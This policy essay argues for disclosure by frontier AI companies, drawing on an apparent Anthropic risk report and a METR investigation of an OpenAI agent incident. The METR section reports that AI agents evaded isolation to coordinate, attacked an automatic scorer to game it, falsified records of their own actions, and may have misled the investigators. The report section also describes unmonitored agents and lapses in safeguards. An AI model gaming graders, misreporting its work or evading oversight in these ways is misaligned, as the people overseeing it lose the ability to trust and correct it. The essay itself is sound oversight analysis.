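Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) goes well beyond what these laws require the company to publish. It covers the dangers of misaligned models, AI that automates research, and biological and chemical weapons. It also discloses an unreleased model, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a close reading of the 186-page document, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

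The section on misalignment sets out its argument step by step. Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from two unknown kinds, one that would appear across a broad range of situations ("pervasive") and one that would appear only in narrow ones. It breaks each risk down in the same way:

risk = chance that the problem exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards would miss

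The report fills in these terms with phrases such as "very unlikely", which is how Anthropic rates the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm. Many of the report's claims depend on an earlier claim that the models are bad at acting covertly, and Anthropic concedes that they would fail if that claim were false. The argument leads to a risk rating of "very low", the same as in the previous report, but Anthropic raised it to "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the change.

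Thezvi accepts the rating but not all the reasoning. He argues that if a model were misaligned in many situations and nobody had noticed, safeguards that depend on noticing would be unlikely to help. He also points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one set of tests, and that the company found out only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look back. This is strong evidence against relying on Anthropic's monitoring, though the company found and published the problem itself.

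The report also discloses things that a company worried only about its image would have left out. Agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also handled 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Thezvi had been sceptical of risk reports, but disclosures like these changed his mind.

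Anthropic also changed the threshold for novel weapons that it uses to assess its own models. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company thinks its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a rating is less informative if the company can change the threshold just before an assessment.

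One incident in the report is blacked out. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can order an outside review of these reports but had not done so. METR has reviewed parts of the reports under agreements with Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

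METR reviewed the August edition twice, on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It could remove non-public information from that review, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

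That review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the period covered by the report ended on 15 July. Anthropic had released a new Opus model by then. An outside review this slow can improve the next report, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

### METR's review of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let outsiders investigate before it had finished its own inquiry. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at its offices in July and August 2026. They spoke to nine researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files that the AI agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

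The results are in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had an impossible task because the test's designers had accidentally included vulnerabilities that nobody could exploit.

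The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 7% of the records contained a faked result, though every fake the investigators found was small and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of the tampering targeted a scorer check that OpenAI had never switched on.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover whether the company's safeguards worked, how good its own investigation was, or what its agents had been doing since May. The investigators could not run the main model involved. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but the company allowed only 30 in the public report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

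The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

Even so, the review shows why outsiders should be able to ask for more than a company first offers. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records. When the investigators objected that the data was incomplete, the company invited them back twice and supplied most of the rest. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their account as a result.

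The EU AI Act's exemption for research models might not cover the whole incident. It might apply to the research prototype that ran about 95% of the attacking agents, but about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

Wijk and colleagues admit that wanting to keep companies cooperating affected some of their choices about wording and redactions, as it did in METR's earlier report on four companies. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, and a law requiring it after serious incidents.

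### What people have proposed

In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed in *Time* that companies publish their "safety cases", which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several such arguments, including that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, and that it can do harm but is trustworthy. Readers of a published safety case can challenge a particular step, as thezvi did with Anthropic's.

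Kokotajlo and Ball also wanted companies to disclose major new capabilities when they first see them, even if no product has them yet. Charnock and colleagues have proposed something similar for models that companies use in-house. Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2 suggests a company can do this without revealing how it built the model.

Another proposal is to give staff and outside reviewers the assessment before anyone edits it for the public. Amodei's September plan would largely do this for reviewers by giving evaluators the same access as an employee. Anthropic already gives all full-time staff the unredacted version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals. Employees who can read both versions can tell if the public one is misleading.

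METR proposes that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, neither of which METR could do at OpenAI.

Companies could also publish what their leaders and staff think the odds of catastrophe are. Amodei has published his own estimate, but nobody seems to have worked out the idea in detail. In a useful version, companies would ask everyone the same question every year, name the leaders but keep other staff anonymous, and publish the full distribution of answers. This would also fill the gap left by the surveys of published researchers.

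The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would create national rules. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its own successors. Obernolte, a Republican, has not agreed to the changes. Thezvi considers Anthropic's leaked draft variation on the bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He isn't sure the draft would be better than no law, given how much state law it would override.

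### Five objections

Critics of disclosure object that it gives away secrets, helps attackers, produces boilerplate, suggests false precision, and makes people less candid in internal documents. These objections don't apply equally to every proposal.

| Proposal | Secrets | Dangerous detail | Boilerplate | False precision | Less candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the full safety case | Serious | Serious | Moderate | Moderate | Serious |
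| Disclose internal models and capabilities | Serious | Moderate | Moderate | Minor | Minor |
| Give staff and reviewers the unedited assessment | Moderate | Moderate | Minor | Minor | Serious |
| Investigate incidents independently | Moderate | Serious | Minor | Minor | Moderate |
| Publish leaders' and staff's estimates | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Serious | Moderate |
| FRONTIER Act reports and audits | Moderate | Moderate | Serious | Minor | Moderate |

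A full safety case may reveal how a company trains its models, which competitors would want to know. Companies can redact those parts and have a reviewer check the redactions, as in METR's agreement with Anthropic. The reviewer sees the full text and can tell readers if a redacted passage mattered. Sharing the unredacted version with thousands of employees makes leaks more likely, but many of them already know the confidential details.

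Publishing details of safeguards can help someone defeat them, and a report on a hack can teach others how to repeat it. Security researchers have dealt with this problem for years. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A delay would work less well if nobody knows how to fix a weakness in a model. The company could then give the details to a regulator and tell the public only that the weakness exists and how serious it is.

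Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors show how easily a legal duty to disclose can produce boilerplate. A broad requirement to describe risks under the FRONTIER Act might well produce more. Lawmakers can prevent some of it by asking for specific facts, such as the date of an incident, the number of hours a model ran unmonitored, or every change to a safety threshold since the last report. A company can't copy these from last year's document, and an auditor can check them.

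Critics object that probability estimates give false precision, and surveys of AI researchers support the objection, since small changes in a question moved the answers a lot. But words can be just as imprecise, and their imprecision is harder to notice. "Very unlikely" means a chance of 0 to 10% on the scale used by the UN's climate panel, and 5 to 20% on the one used by US intelligence agencies. If an outcome is "very unlikely" and safeguards would miss 40% of the harm, the expected harm across the two scales is anywhere from 0 to 8% of the possible harm. Anthropic may well mean something much smaller, but a numerical range would make that clear.

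A published estimate is also easy to fake, but it would still commit the leader to a figure. If an email disclosed in a later lawsuit gave a much higher one, everyone could compare the two. Making that comparison possible is a good reason to publish estimates, though it is also why a company's lawyers would advise against it.

The objection about candour is the hardest to answer. If engineers know that strangers will read an assessment, they may soften it or discuss the worst parts by phone. A company could also write one document for itself and another for readers, and the published risk report would then be public relations. Anthropic's report is some evidence against this, since much of it embarrasses the company. But Anthropic chose to publish it, and a company required to publish might behave differently.

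American aviation law partly solves this problem by barring courts from admitting the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so investigators can state a cause without deciding who pays. Congress could give the same protection to independent reports on AI incidents, and perhaps to the assessments that companies give their reviewers. If the protection also covered the underlying logs and emails, people harmed by an AI system would lose some of the best evidence of what the company knew. Congress could avoid this by protecting only the report and letting courts use the records behind it, as they largely can after a plane crash.
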